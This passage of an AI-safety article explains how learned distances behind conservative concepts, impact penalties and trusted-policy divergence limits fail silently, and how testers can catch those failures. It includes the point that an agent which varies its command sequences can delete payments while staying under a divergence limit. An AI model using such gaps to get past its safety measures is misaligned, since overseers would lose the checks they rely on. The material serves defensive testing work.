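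In an earlier comment, Christiano (2016) suggests making the object that is most likely to be a burrito, instead of the most burrito-like object. Yudkowsky is not sure this would be conservative. Suppose the AI has seen fresh burritos labelled as right and stale ones labelled as wrong. To make the label as certain as possible, it might make a burrito far fresher than any real one. It might also learn how people judge burritos and make a strange object that leaves them absolutely certain. He allows that an AI that considered enough hypotheses might avoid both mistakes.

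### A threshold on distance

A limit on distance prevents the AI from going too far in any direction that the encoder represents. Let f be the encoder and x₁, x₂ and so on the approved examples. The distance of a new item x from the concept is

d(x) = minᵢ ‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖

and the system accepts x if d(x) is at most t. To set t, the designers hold back some approved examples. If they hold back 200, they can sort the distances of these and use the 190th smallest as the threshold, so that 95% of them pass.

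This keeps the share of good burritos that the system rejects at about 5%, if future burritos resemble the approved ones. The procedure doesn't use any bad burritos, so the designers can't learn from it how many bad ones will pass.

Engineers use the same method for *out-of-distribution detection*, or recognising inputs that come from a different source than the training data. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) introduced *DUQ*, a method in which each class has one central point and an input far from all of these points counts as unfamiliar. Another common choice is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which gives a difference more weight if the training examples vary little in that direction. Distance-based detection remains in use, and *probly* (2026), a software library for estimating uncertainty, includes DUQ and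 a related method.

Suppose the designers trained the encoder to tell burritos from other dishes. Toxin levels never helped with that, so the encoder leaves them out. The threshold t is 1.0.

| Item | Distance from the nearest approved burrito | System | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary burrito | 0.3 | Accepts | Accept |
| The same burrito with botulinum toxin | 0.3 | Accepts | Reject |
| Burrito in a purple beetroot tortilla | 1.4 | Refuses | Accept |
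| Cardboard model of a burrito | 2.6 | Refuses | Reject |

The poisoned burrito has the same vector as the safe one, so it can be at the centre of the accepted region. Any threshold strict enough to reject the poisoned burrito would also reject the safe one.

The designers could add a toxin reading that bypasses the encoder. If the reading was zero for every approved burrito, a system that divides each difference by its usual variation would treat a burrito with any trace of toxin as infinitely far from the approved ones. But it would do the same for a change in anything else that happened not to vary among them, such as the brand of foil.

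Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with data that has two features, where the correct label depends only on the first. The best classifier ignores the second feature. Suppose a new input's second feature is 1,000 standard deviations from its normal value. If the features are medical measurements, people would want an alarm. If the second feature is the temperature on a distant planet, the classifier is right to ignore it. The training data can be the same in both cases, so a learner can't tell from the data alone whether a toxin is more like the medical measurement or the planet's temperature.

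### Likelihood as a measure of closeness

Designers can also train a *generative model*, which learns how probable each input is, and reject improbable inputs. This looks promising because the model has to account for the whole input, including parts that don't help predict any label.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found a serious problem with using a generative model's probabilities to detect unfamiliar pictures, because the model can assign them higher probability than familiar ones. They trained a model on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on new photographs of the same kind and on pictures of house numbers. The photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where a lower number means a more probable picture. Each picture consists of 3,072 values, so the difference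 is about 3,300 bits per picture in favour of the house numbers. Two other types of generative model showed the same effect. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher probability to the photographs.

According to *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), such models are particularly likely to assign high likelihood to unfamiliar data that is simpler than the training data. Part of the explanation is that a very probable outcome can still be untypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 600 heads. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore tested whether the likelihood of inputs was in the usual range. This caught the unfamiliar data in several of the difficult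 cases, but it would still miss unfamiliar inputs with an ordinary likelihood.

Improving the generative model doesn't necessarily make it better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which familiar values follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar values treats −2 and 2 as equally odd. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar value, it picks out the unfamiliar one 86% of the time. A wrong model centred far below 0 treats higher values as odder and picks correctly 92% of the time. It does better only because the unfamiliar values happen to be higher on average, which designers usually can't know in advance.

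### Feature collapse

Li and colleagues also tested distances between the internal vectors of classifiers. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features that separate cats from trucks don't separate cats from dogs, so the vectors for cats and dogs overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance ranked a dog picture as stranger than a familiar picture only 53.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

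*Feature collapse* occurs when a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same place as familiar ones. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) found a classifier that labelled 93.6% of its test pictures correctly but ranked a picture of a house number as stranger than a familiar picture only 49.8% of the time. With an encoder designed to preserve distances, the ranking was correct 95.9% of the time and accuracy rose to 95.7%. The two encoders also had different architectures, so the constraint on distances may not explain the whole improvement. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) notes that a network with collapsed features can be as accurate as one without, so developers can't find the problem by testing accuracy.

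The constraint requires that for any two inputs x and y,

a · ‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ b · ‖x − y‖

with a above zero. The left half prevents different inputs from landing on the same vector, and the right half prevents small changes from having huge effects. Designers often build the encoder from layers of the form x + g(x). If g never changes by more than L times the change in its input, and L is below 1, each layer satisfies the constraint with a = 1 − L and b = 1 + L. For L = 0.9, two inputs 10 units apart remain at least 1 unit apart after one layer. After ten layers, the guaranteed distance is only a billionth of a unit.

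*Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) notes that most researchers let L exceed 1 because this works better, although the guarantee then no longer holds. Layers that shrink the image can also reintroduce collapse by discarding some of its fine detail.

Even a perfect guarantee would only preserve a distance between the raw inputs, which somebody has to choose. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) note that choosing one is difficult for complex data. They also found that the uncertainty estimates from such methods predicted the model's errors poorly when conditions changed. If the input is a photograph, toxin changes no pixels, so the distance between x and y is zero and the constraint guarantees nothing. If the input also includes the toxin level in grams, a lethal dose of botulinum toxin changes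 that number by less than 0.001, while a purple tortilla might change the picture by 50.

### Is unfamiliarity the right thing to detect?

Li and colleagues conclude that methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs test for the wrong thing. Distance-based methods test whether an input's features lie far from the training features. Other methods test whether a classifier is uncertain about the label, but a classifier can be confident about kinds of things that were absent from its training data. Across 14 image models, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, confidence-based methods accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

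Many distance measures also include irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues kept only the features that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images, detection by Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to select those features, and features that worked for one set of unfamiliar images could make detection worse for another.

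One of their experiments closely resembles the burrito problem. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It then recognised bottles and cans as something else, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. A designer who labels botulinum toxin as wrong could likewise teach the system to reject only similar toxins.

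Larger models reduce the problem slowly. Even the largest one tested, trained on images from across the internet, produced features for some unfamiliar images that a simple classifier couldn't separate from those of familiar ones. Li and colleagues still consider extensive training on many classes useful, and a dish with nothing in common with a burrito may be easy to catch. But a perfect detector would also flag a safe burrito with a new kind of salsa, because it detects whether something is new rather than whether people would approve of it.

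### Different things with the same output

The best-known mistakes of image classifiers occur when a change too small for people to notice alters the answer. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied the reverse, where the image's content changes but the answer stays the same. They call this *excessive invariance*.

Researchers built an image classifier that can run backwards. Its last layer contains 1,000 numbers that determine the label and many others that do not affect it. They combined the 1,000 numbers from one picture with the other numbers from a second picture, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second picture but produced exactly the same 1,000 outputs as the first. A distance based on those outputs would therefore be zero between two images that look completely different. The network's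 error rate was similar to that of standard classifiers of the time, and a related attack also worked on an ordinary network.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training objective, which rewards outputs that predict the label but doesn't reward using every feature that could. They propose training a second network to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and training the main network to make that prediction impossible. This forces information about the label into the outputs. The method can't help with toxin, which predicted nothing in the training data.

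A comment on the burrito article suggests that training against adversarial examples might produce more conservative concepts. This kind of training teaches a model to give the same answer for every input within some distance of a training example. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) show how this can backfire in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They tested a model proven to label at least 87% of the test images of handwritten digits correctly, even if somebody changed every pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

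One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within that limit so that they looked like other digits. For 88% of the edited images, at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new digit. The model agreed with people on only 12% of the 50. The proof was correct, but it assumed that any image within the limit still showed the same digit. An automated attack changed about 25 pixels per image. On the images whose digit had changed, an undefended network agreed with people 80% of the time, while the defended networks agreed 27% to 58% of the time.

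### As hard as the concept itself

These failures raise the question of how hard it would be to find the right distance. Tramèr and colleagues say that a distance is aligned with people's labels if

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)

whenever x and x₁ have the same label and x₂ has a different one. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the whole classification task perfectly. To see why, take one safe burrito and one object that isn't a safe burrito. With an aligned distance, a new item is a safe burrito exactly when it lies closer to the safe burrito than to the other object. Whoever has the distance therefore has a perfect test for safe burritos, which is what the designers lacked to begin with.

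A conservative concept only requires that everything within the threshold be safe, and plenty of good burritos may lie outside it. A distance that is zero between identical things and infinite between all others meets this requirement. It is easy to define, but the AI could then only copy the approved burritos exactly. The proof doesn't show how hard it is to find a less strict distance that admits useful new burritos and still excludes every poisonous one.

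Language models might offer a better starting point, since their training text includes descriptions of poisons. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that vectors from the language model LLaMA3-70B match the structure of categories more clearly than older word vectors do. But a boundary also has to handle close cases. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) tested whether models could tell which of two items is more typical of a category, such as a tumbler or a shot glass for "glass". The models did better when people had named one item far more readily than the other. A typical item can also be unsafe, since a poisoned burrito can be typical in every other way.

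People don't agree on the boundaries of some concepts. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compares language models with classic psychological data in which membership is a matter of degree, so that a dress is a more typical piece of clothing than a plaster for a cut. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) examines how language models represent three pairs of concepts. The pairs range from computer science and Shakespeare, which any reader can tell apart, to hate speech and other speech, on which even trained annotators systematically disagree. Anyone who sets a single threshold has to choose a side in such disputes, and those who use it may not realise that there was a choice.

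### Several extensions instead of one

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the low-impact proposal discussed earlier, favours keeping the choice open. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes a system that learns from pictures, with the word "happy" written on those of smiling people and "sad" on those of unsmiling people. At first, the expression and the word always match. Once the system encounters a smiling face marked "sad", it can no longer treat expression and word as one feature. *Concept extrapolation* means extending a concept across such a change. The system produces several candidate versions of the concept, here one based on faces and one based on words, and people can choose between them.

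With the teacher's numbers, the candidates might be "odd", "odd from 3 to 19" and "prime from 3 to 19". Asking about 9 and 21 would identify the right one. A conservative learner would refuse both numbers without asking, and might never find out that 9 was acceptable.

If nobody is available to answer, the system can look for a plan that does reasonably well under every candidate. Armstrong suggests, for example, adding the logarithms of the candidates' scores. Suppose one plan scores 100 for words and 1 for faces, while another scores 12 for each. The first plan has the higher average, 50.5 to 12, but the second has the higher sum of logarithms, 5.0 to 4.6. He calls this a placeholder rather than a full method, and it fails if the candidates reward opposite outcomes.

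Real data contains far more than two features. Armstrong describes images in which a zero sits above another zero, or a one above another one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a system could use any curve of either digit to classify the image. The system learns from unlabelled examples which features can vary independently. If it sees many images with a zero above a one, it learns that the top and bottom digits can differ.

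Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that something new is always happening. For example, the record of Bitcoin transactions grows longer every day, and any concept could reverse its meaning once the record reached a particular length. Armstrong would ignore such reversals unless there was evidence for them, and he accepted that human judgment decides which changes matter. He believes concepts can be extended safely, but he said no theory shows that this must succeed or must fail, and he considers it mostly a question for experiments.

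Asking people works only if the candidates disagree. If no burrito in a kitchen's records contained toxin, the system has no basis for producing a candidate that excludes it. The AI might then make a poisoned burrito with beans that have sat in a warm, sealed container for days. Every candidate accepts the burrito, and its distance of 0.3 is far below the threshold, so the system asks nobody about it and logs it among the day's most confident approvals.

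## How can a distance be tested when nobody can state the right one?

The kitchen's system approved the poisoned burrito at a distance of 0.3, and its designers had no correct distance to compare it with. Testers therefore usually ask people which things are alike and count how often the learned distance matches their judgments.

### Which is the odd one out?

In a *triplet judgment*, a person sees three items and picks the one least like the other two, which then count as the closest pair. In another version, one item is the reference and the person says which of the other two is more like it. People don't give a number in either version, so they don't have to agree on what "7 out of 10" means.

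Psychologists have collected many such judgments for THINGS, a set of pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2023) used 1.46 million of them, from 5,301 online workers, to test image models. For each triplet, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between the model's vectors for every pair of pictures and took the picture outside the closest pair as the model's answer.

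A model that picks the odd one out of three objects at random is right a third of the time, and no model can be right every time, because people disagree. Most people would say the candelabra is the odd one out among a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but there is no obvious choice among a knife, a table and a candelabra. The psychologists collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets and estimated from them that the best possible score is about 67%.

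The objects form about 1.06 billion triplets, so 1.46 million judgments cover only 0.14% of them, as Dondera notes in *Towards Learning Image Similarity from General Triplet Labels*. The number of triplets grows with the cube of the number of objects, so doubling the objects would produce about eight times as many triplets. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* reports that the collection now holds 4.7 million judgments, which still cover only 0.44% of the triplets.

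Low coverage matters less for broad similarity. There are only 1.7 million pairs of objects, so 4.7 million triplets include each pair about eight times on average. A statistical model fitted to the judgments also predicts new ones well, which suggests that the missing judgments mostly follow the same pattern.

Fine differences are harder to cover. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) notes that the triplets consist of randomly chosen images, so people's answers mostly reflect broad categories. If 19 of the objects are kitchen containers, they form 969 triplets, and a random sample of 4.7 million triplets would include only about four of them. A tea robot's designers need to know how the distance treats kitchens that differ in one gas tap, and they learn little about that from a test made up mostly of comparisons like whether a jug is more similar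 to a bowl or to a horse.

### What makes a model agree with people?

Muttenthaler and colleagues found that a model's size and architecture had essentially no effect on its agreement with people. Accuracy at naming objects was also barely correlated with agreement (0.099 across all their models). Training data and the training objective mattered much more. Networks with the same architecture but different objectives scored quite differently, and models trained on pictures with text generally did better than those trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

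The researchers also used some of the judgments to fit a linear transformation, which stretches and rotates a model's vectors. This improved agreement on two other sets of judgments as well. Even so, the image-and-text models and a very large image classifier in *Human alignment of neural network representations* all scored between 60% and 61.5%. The image-and-text models had similar scores despite learning from between 400 million and 6.6 billion images, so more data of the same kind seemed unlikely to close the gap.

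Those models are now old. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) later traced part of the gap to broad categories. Image models could tell which dog breeds are alike, but they did not consistently represent what dogs share with fish. One classifier placed lizards near plants and fruit that had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

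To correct this, the researchers fitted one model to the THINGS judgments, used it to label a much larger set of triplets, and trained other models to reproduce those labels. They then tested the models on new judgments from 473 people.

| What the triplet tests | Models before tuning | Models after tuning | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
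| Fine differences within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| The boundary of a category | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

A model's score can exceed the rate at which people agree with each other because the test compares the model with the majority's answer, which individuals often don't give. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model from 2025, scored about the same as or slightly above the better untuned image models, and well below the tuned ones. It has since been superseded, but its result shows that general ability doesn't guarantee humanlike judgments of similarity.

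How closely a learned distance matches human judgment also depends on what is being compared. Garcia and Isik (2025), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, collected 49,484 odd-one-out judgments of three-second videos in which two people interact. Because people disagreed with each other, no measure could explain more than 21.3% of the variation in human similarity judgments. Similarity between written captions explained 13.4%, the best untuned video model explained 12.4%, and a much newer untuned model explained 8.6%. Tuning the newer model on the human judgments raised its score to 17.2% on videos it had not seen in training.

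These results suggest that designers should tune a learned distance on human judgments rather than wait for a larger model. But the tuned image models were all trained to copy one teacher model, so they may share its mistakes.

### Do large models converge on one similarity structure?

If all capable models arrived at the same distances, designers might trust those distances without asking people. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that models trained on different data, even one on pictures and another on text, move towards a shared representation of reality as they improve. Their main measure is the share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common, which they applied to 1,024 captioned pictures.

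Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can appear more alike by chance. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best score. Two models with 2 layers each allow 4 comparisons, while two with 50 layers each allow 2,500, so the best score is higher even if the models are unrelated. Some measures also give inflated similarity scores when the vectors have more entries.

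Gröger and colleagues' correction pairs each picture with a random caption, repeats the comparison many times, and counts only agreement above what this shuffling produces. A measure that compares all similarities at once had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability before the correction and 0.45 after it. The correlation for overlap between neighbours stayed at about 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly agree about which items are neighbours, but not about the distances between them.

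Agreement on neighbours also looks weaker in larger collections. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found an average overlap of 0.135 between an image model's neighbours and a language model's in a collection of 1,024 items, and 0.008 in one of 15 million. In the small collection, a car may have the same nearest neighbour in both models because there is only one other car. In the large one, its nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose in the image model, but a caption that mentions the same make in the language model.

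*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that agreement between models extends beyond local neighbours. For each model, it connects all the items into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, and it finds that two models' trees share more links as the models become more capable. When the linked items must also be equally far apart in both models, agreement weakens and the trend flattens.

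The newest paper, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), attributes much of the conflict to differences in the strength of the tests. About 88% of the tree links that two models share connect an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree test mostly repeats the neighbour test. The drop in large collections happens at least partly because the ten nearest neighbours lie closer to an item when there are more items. The paper also shows that the shuffling correction can remove a trend because of how it treats the best match across layers. When Shi and colleagues compared language models at a fixed layer instead, the trend kept its direction, so they leave open whether models converge on all distances.

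*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says researchers don't agree on what the models converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the convergence may come from spurious correlations instead of a shared reality.

Agreement between models about which items are nearest neighbours would help some safety proposals more than others. A filter that returns the nearest acceptable action uses only the order of distances. An impact penalty and a concept threshold also use the size of distances, and the evidence that models converge on size is weaker. None of these experiments compared models on pairs that a planner had chosen. Two models may make the same mistake, such as placing a kitchen with the gas on close to one with the gas off, because neither learned from pictures that showed the difference.

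### Perceptual distances

Engineers who compress or generate images have distances designed to match human judgments of how different two images look. LPIPS, from 2018, compares the internal features that a network computes for two images, with weights fitted to people's judgments of which of two distorted images looks closer to the original. DreamSim, from 2023, was trained on people's judgments about generated images that differ in things like pose, layout and content.

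Both match people's judgments better than a pixel comparison does, at least on images like those in their training data. When a program changes an image specifically to reduce such a distance, the distance tends to match people's judgments less well. The program can find images that the network places close together even though people see an obvious difference. A high score on ordinary images gives little information about how quickly the match worsens.

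### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that calling two things similar means little until someone adds in what respect. In his example of luggage at an airport, a spectator may compare the suitcases by shape and colour, while the pilot cares more about weight and the passengers care about destination and owner. Each of them can be consistent about which two suitcases are most alike, but their answers will differ.

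Experimenters can tell people which kind of similarity to judge. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* describes a triplet task with 190 objects in which some people compared appearance, others compared use, and others chose the objects they would most likely find together. Toothpaste and a toothbrush would probably be matched often by people choosing objects found together and rarely by people comparing appearance. For the cleaning robot, "Which room looks more like this one?" is a poor question. A better one is "Which room would be easier to put right?"

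The answer also depends on what else is in the triplet. In *Core dimensions of human material perception*, people judged chrome to be similar to moonstone when the alternative was paper, but not when it was tin. *Valence as principal dimension of the semantic space in primary progressive aphasia* makes the same point about words. If "cow" and "dolphin" appear together only once, their measured similarity depends heavily on whether the third word is "music" or "calf". Experimenters reduce this effect by showing each pair in many triplets. This gives a good average, but a safety test may need the answer for one particular context.

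Human similarity can also depend on direction. The psychologist Amos Tversky reported in 1977 that people considered North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea. He explained this by comparing features. If A and B are the features of items a and b, then

s(a, b) = θ·f(A and B) − α·f(A only) − β·f(B only)

Here s(a, b) is how similar a seems to b, f measures how much a set of features stands out, and θ, α and β are weights. People pay more attention to the item they are asking about, so α is larger than β. Suppose f is 5 for the shared features, 1 for the features only North Korea has, and 4 for those only China has. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, North Korea's similarity to China is 5 − 0.8 − 0.8, or 3.4, and China's similarity to North Korea is 5 − 3.2 − 0.2, or 1.6.

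An odd-one-out judgment cannot show that the distance from one item to another differs from the distance back, because picking a pair gives no direction between the two items. A question that compares items to a reference item can show this difference, but neither kind of question measures how much easier it is to break a vase than to mend it.

The test also depends on whose judgments the testers collect. Garcia and Isik recruited their video judges through one American university's research platform, and the judges' average age was 19.5. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that similarity may vary between individuals and cultures, and that a technical system shouldn't always copy human mistakes.

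Finally, people can't judge the distance between outcomes they don't understand. Two versions of a long program may differ in one line that lets an intruder in, and a reviewer who misses the line will call them nearly identical. The laboratory's researchers would have said the same about photographs of their samples before and after thawing. People usually give an answer anyway, so the test records look complete.

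### Tests that need no stated distance

A tester can often tell that a distance is wrong without knowing the right one. The tester only needs to know that one change did serious harm and another did none, and to see that the distance is larger for the harmless change. The table applies five such tests to failures like those in the earlier examples.

| Test | Silent failure it would catch | Silent failure it would miss |
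|---|---|---|
| Planted pairs with known consequences | Impact penalty: unplugging the freezer costs less than moving a chair | A harm that nobody thought of planting |
| Changes that matter and changes that don't | Concept boundary: adding toxin leaves the distance unchanged | Changes that do harm only in combination |
| Search for pairs rated near but judged far | Nearest action: a small correction steers the car towards a cyclist | A poisoned burrito that judges can't tell from a safe one |
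| Disagreement between separately trained distances | Trusted policy: one imitator of the bookkeepers allows an act that another almost rules out | A plug that stayed in its socket in every encoder's training data |
| An outcome score that the system never sees | Trusted policy: bank records reveal deleted payments | Harm that the score doesn't cover, or that appears after the test |

### Planted pairs

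In a planted pair, the testers cause the harm themselves, so they know what happened even if it leaves no visible trace. The laboratory could fill its freezer with worthless samples, unplug it overnight and plug it back in. The testers compute the penalty for this night and for 100 harmless changes, such as moving a chair or closing the blinds. If 97 of the harmless changes get a larger penalty than the thaw, the distance has failed. The 600 pairs of maze scenes from Mootz and colleagues were planted pairs for a safety filter. The scenes in each pair differed only in the position of a block.

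To test a distance from a trusted policy, the testers write out an episode in which the agent does something harmful and compute its probability under the reference model. For the bookkeeping agent, they would compute how likely the imitator is to delete a payment. They can then calculate how much of the allowed divergence the agent would use if it did this in every episode, or in one of every 100.

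Testers have to consider every way of performing the act. Suppose an agent could delete the payment using 1,000 different sequences of commands, each with a probability of one in a billion under the imitator. An agent that always runs the same sequence uses 20.7 nats, which exceeds the limit of 20. But the total probability of deletion is one in a million, so an agent that always deletes the payment uses only 13.8 nats if it varies the commands as the imitator would. A tester who checked only one sequence would wrongly conclude that the limit prevents the act.

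Planting harms lets testers examine rare cases without waiting for them to appear in a random sample, but it covers only harms that somebody thought of. The test is more useful if one group chooses the harms and another trains the distance measure. Otherwise, the developers may add unplugging a freezer to the training data but leave out unplugging an incubator. Past accidents are a good source of harms to plant because they include some that people failed to foresee.

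### Changes that matter and changes that don't

A distance can be tested by checking whether it responds to changes that matter and ignores those that don't. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt did this in 2021 for measures of how much two neural networks differ internally. They didn't need to know the correct distance, because they could observe how the networks behaved. They removed parts of a network's internal representation and checked whether each measure detected the removals that hurt performance. They also trained networks from different random starting points and checked whether each measure exaggerated differences that had little effect on behaviour. The measures had different weaknesses, and in some settings all of them appeared to fail.

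In *But Are These Images Conceptually Similar?*, Roberts, Velioglu and colleagues tested image distances in a similar way on photographs of clothing. The table shows LPIPS, where a lower number means closer, and two similarity scores, where a higher number means more alike. SSIM is an older formula that compares local patterns of pixels. CSIM, the researchers' own method, compares images by learned concepts such as stripes or long sleeves.

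| Change to the photograph | LPIPS | SSIM | CSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 0.448 | 0.663 | 0.953 |
| Padded with a border | 0.502 | 0.590 | 0.917 |
| Colour removed | 0.066 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Replaced by a plain white image | 0.457 | 0.731 | 0.069 |

LPIPS places a blank image closer to the original photograph than a copy with a border added. SSIM makes the same mistake, and also places the blank image closer than a shifted copy. CSIM ranks the blank image correctly, but Roberts and colleagues chose the number of concepts to do well on this kind of test, so its score is partly a result of tuning.

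All three measures register almost no change when colour is removed, although the researchers class its removal as significant. Whether this is a fault depends on what the measure is used for. Colour doesn't matter to a designer searching for a type of neckline, but it does to a customer who ordered a red dress. Testers therefore have to decide which changes matter before they can learn anything from the test, but this is easier than assigning a correct distance to each change.

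For the burrito, the testers would add toxin in one case and change the brand of foil in another. This finds both silent failures, where the distance barely reacts to the toxin, and loud ones, where it reacts so strongly to the foil that it rejects good burritos. The test works less well for changes that are harmful only in combination. Lending out the spare key, sending the caretaker home and locking the building are each harmless alone, but can be harmful together. A list of 30 changes contains 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and few testers will try them all.

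### Searching for pairs rated near but judged far

Because people choose the cases in the first two tests but a planner chooses them in actual use, testers can come closer to actual use by having a program search for cases. The program starts from an approved item and looks for alternatives that score well on the task and stay within the accepted distance. Testers then show the results to people, or run them in a simulator, and keep every case that is actually far from the approved item. Jacobsen and colleagues used a reversed classifier to produce such cases directly, building an image that gave exactly the same outputs as a completely different one.

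To test the steering filter, the program could vary the road, the traffic and the proposed angle, searching for small corrections that bring the car close to another person. It would find the cyclist quickly if the simulator contains cyclists. It would miss the problem in a simulator built from the same quiet roads as the classifier's training data.

The test should search at least as hard as the system will. In Tian and colleagues' task with a wall, the planner's success rose for 11 rounds and then fell. A test that stopped after 10 rounds would have shown only improvement. If the planner will compare 10,000 candidates, a test with 100,000 leaves some room for later upgrades. Even then, finding no failures is weak evidence that the distance is sound when there are enormously many options, as in Kwa and colleagues' search for extreme rewards.

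The search also depends on whoever judges the results. If the program offers a burrito made with beans that became toxic in a warm, sealed container, most people who see only a photograph will approve it. A laboratory test would detect the toxin, but somebody has to order the test. After adding the failures to the training data, developers should run a new search, because good performance on the old cases may only reflect memorisation.

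### Disagreement between separately trained distances

Testers can train several encoders and look for pairs on which the encoders disagree. Different encoders measure distance on different scales, so the testers first rank each encoder's pairs from nearest to furthest. If one encoder ranks a pair of kitchens 40th out of 1,000 and another ranks it 990th, at least one of them is badly wrong about it. The testers send only such pairs to an expert. Disagreement can also reveal faults that occur in only some training runs, such as those suggested by the spread of results in the future-task experiments of Krakovna and colleagues.

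The method also works on a trusted policy. If the company trains three imitators of its bookkeepers on different records, and they assign very different probabilities to deleting a payment, the records don't establish how likely a bookkeeper is to delete it. Cohen and colleagues' pessimistic imitator uses such differences automatically by taking the lowest probability.

How well a tester can find errors by looking for disagreement between encoders depends on how independent their errors are. Suppose each of five encoders misses 10% of harmful changes. If their errors are independent, all five miss only one harmful change in 100,000. But if 2% of harmful changes involve something missing from all the training data, all five miss at least those 2%, and adding more encoders with the same gap doesn't help. LPIPS, SSIM and CSIM work in very different ways, but all three nearly ignore colour, so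 looking for disagreement between them would not have revealed this.

Results on human similarity suggest that encoders will be more independent if they differ in training data and objectives rather than just architecture. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that data and objectives affected agreement with people while architecture didn't, so five architectures trained on the same pictures may add little. However, those experiments didn't measure shared blind spots directly. Tuning every encoder on the same human judgments weakens the test because it can make the encoders less independent. In later experiments by Muttenthaler and colleagues, models with very different internal similarities became much more alike after such tuning.

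High agreement also has to be compared with the agreement expected by chance, which testers can estimate using the shuffling method of Gröger and colleagues. They should also use a dense collection, with many similar cases, because two encoders show very little agreement when they both match a kitchen to the only other kitchen among 1,000 rooms.

### A score the system never sees

The remaining test measures what happened, without using the distance. The testers choose an outcome that people care about and keep its measurement out of training, as with SafeLife's hidden score. The laboratory could put a temperature recorder in the freezer. The bookkeeping company could compare its agent's accounts with the bank's own records, and the kitchen could send a random 1% of burritos for laboratory testing.

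The testers then run the system several times, allowing it more search or a weaker penalty each time, and plot the hidden score next to the measured distance. If the hidden score gets worse while the distance stays in its accepted range, they have found a silent failure, even if they don't know its cause. A temperature recorder shows that samples have thawed whether the robot pulled the plug, left the door open or blocked the air vent. This test can therefore catch harms that nobody would have thought of planting.

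The harm has to happen during the test. If the agent deletes payments in 1% of episodes, the company needs to audit about 300 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a deletion. Rarer disasters require many more audits, and nobody wants to cause them on purpose, so testers have to use simulations or worthless samples. Tests can also miss slow harm. A robot that leaves the freezer slightly too warm may pass every test and still spoil the samples over several months.

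The hidden score also becomes less reliable when a developer uses it to choose between versions of the robot. Suppose the developer compares 20 equally safe versions, and chance variation in the score has a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best result will be about 1.9 above the true value. If the developer keeps adjusting the robot and measuring again, the hidden score gradually becomes another target. Keeping a second measurement for a single final check avoids this, but only if the developer doesn't adjust the robot after a bad result.
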